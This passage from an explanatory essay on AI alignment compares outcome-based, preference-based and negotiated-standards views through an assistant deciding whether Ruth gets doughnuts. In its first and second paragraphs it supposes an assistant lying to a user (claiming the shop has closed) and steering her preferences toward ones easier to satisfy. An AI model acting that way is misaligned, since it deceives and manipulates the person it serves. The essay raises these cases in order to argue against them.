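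Kazeev and Phan call a related danger the paternalism loophole. A system that aims only for good outcomes will learn that lies can produce them. Exaggerating how well a treatment works, for example, makes patients more likely to stick to it. The assistant could likewise keep Ruth off doughnuts by telling her the shop has closed. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit on the system that no benefit can outweigh. This rules out the lie but still lets the assistant remind Ruth about the salad in the fridge. It doesn't settle how often the assistant should remind her after she has said no.

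*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that searching for the right preference is the wrong goal. People construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, such as health, pleasure or loyalty to a friend. Sometimes these values have no common scale, so there is no complete ranking to find. Preferences also change. If Ruth learns something new, an assistant can reasonably serve the preference she would have with better information. But if she becomes a different sort of person, neither her old nor her new preferences are better informed. An assistant that maximises her current preferences may also have an incentive to shift them towards something easier to satisfy.

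Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which people would have to negotiate and agree on. Their suggestions include admitting uncertainty, respecting the values behind a request, leaving hard choices to the person and refusing to harm others. On this view, the assistant should make sure Ruth can choose between salad and doughnuts with good information and without manipulation, rather than decide which would make her life go best. They add that RLHF already works partly this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than report what they personally want.

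One reply is that to respect the values behind Ruth's request, the assistant still has to infer them from what she says and does, and judge when a purchase goes against them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must learn each user's preferences, but they distinguish this from learning how to help in light of those preferences. They also accept reward functions for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries. Their objection therefore has little force while Ruth's assistant is choosing between brands of milk, but it applies once the assistant starts deciding whether she should give up sugar.

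Kazeev and Phan object to negotiating standards because the people involved may hold bad values, which the negotiation could then endorse. They would instead set a minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and respect for law, and allow variation above it. This minimum does not settle Ruth's case, because they treat a contested choice of goal as a legitimate trade-off between values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that current training methods fix their standard when developers collect the data, while users and society keep changing.

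Ruth could settle part of the question herself by telling the assistant at noon to keep doughnuts out of the house, whatever she says at six. The assistant would then have her permission to overrule her. But if she cancels the instruction at six, it has to decide whether she has changed her mind or is doing what she asked it to guard against.
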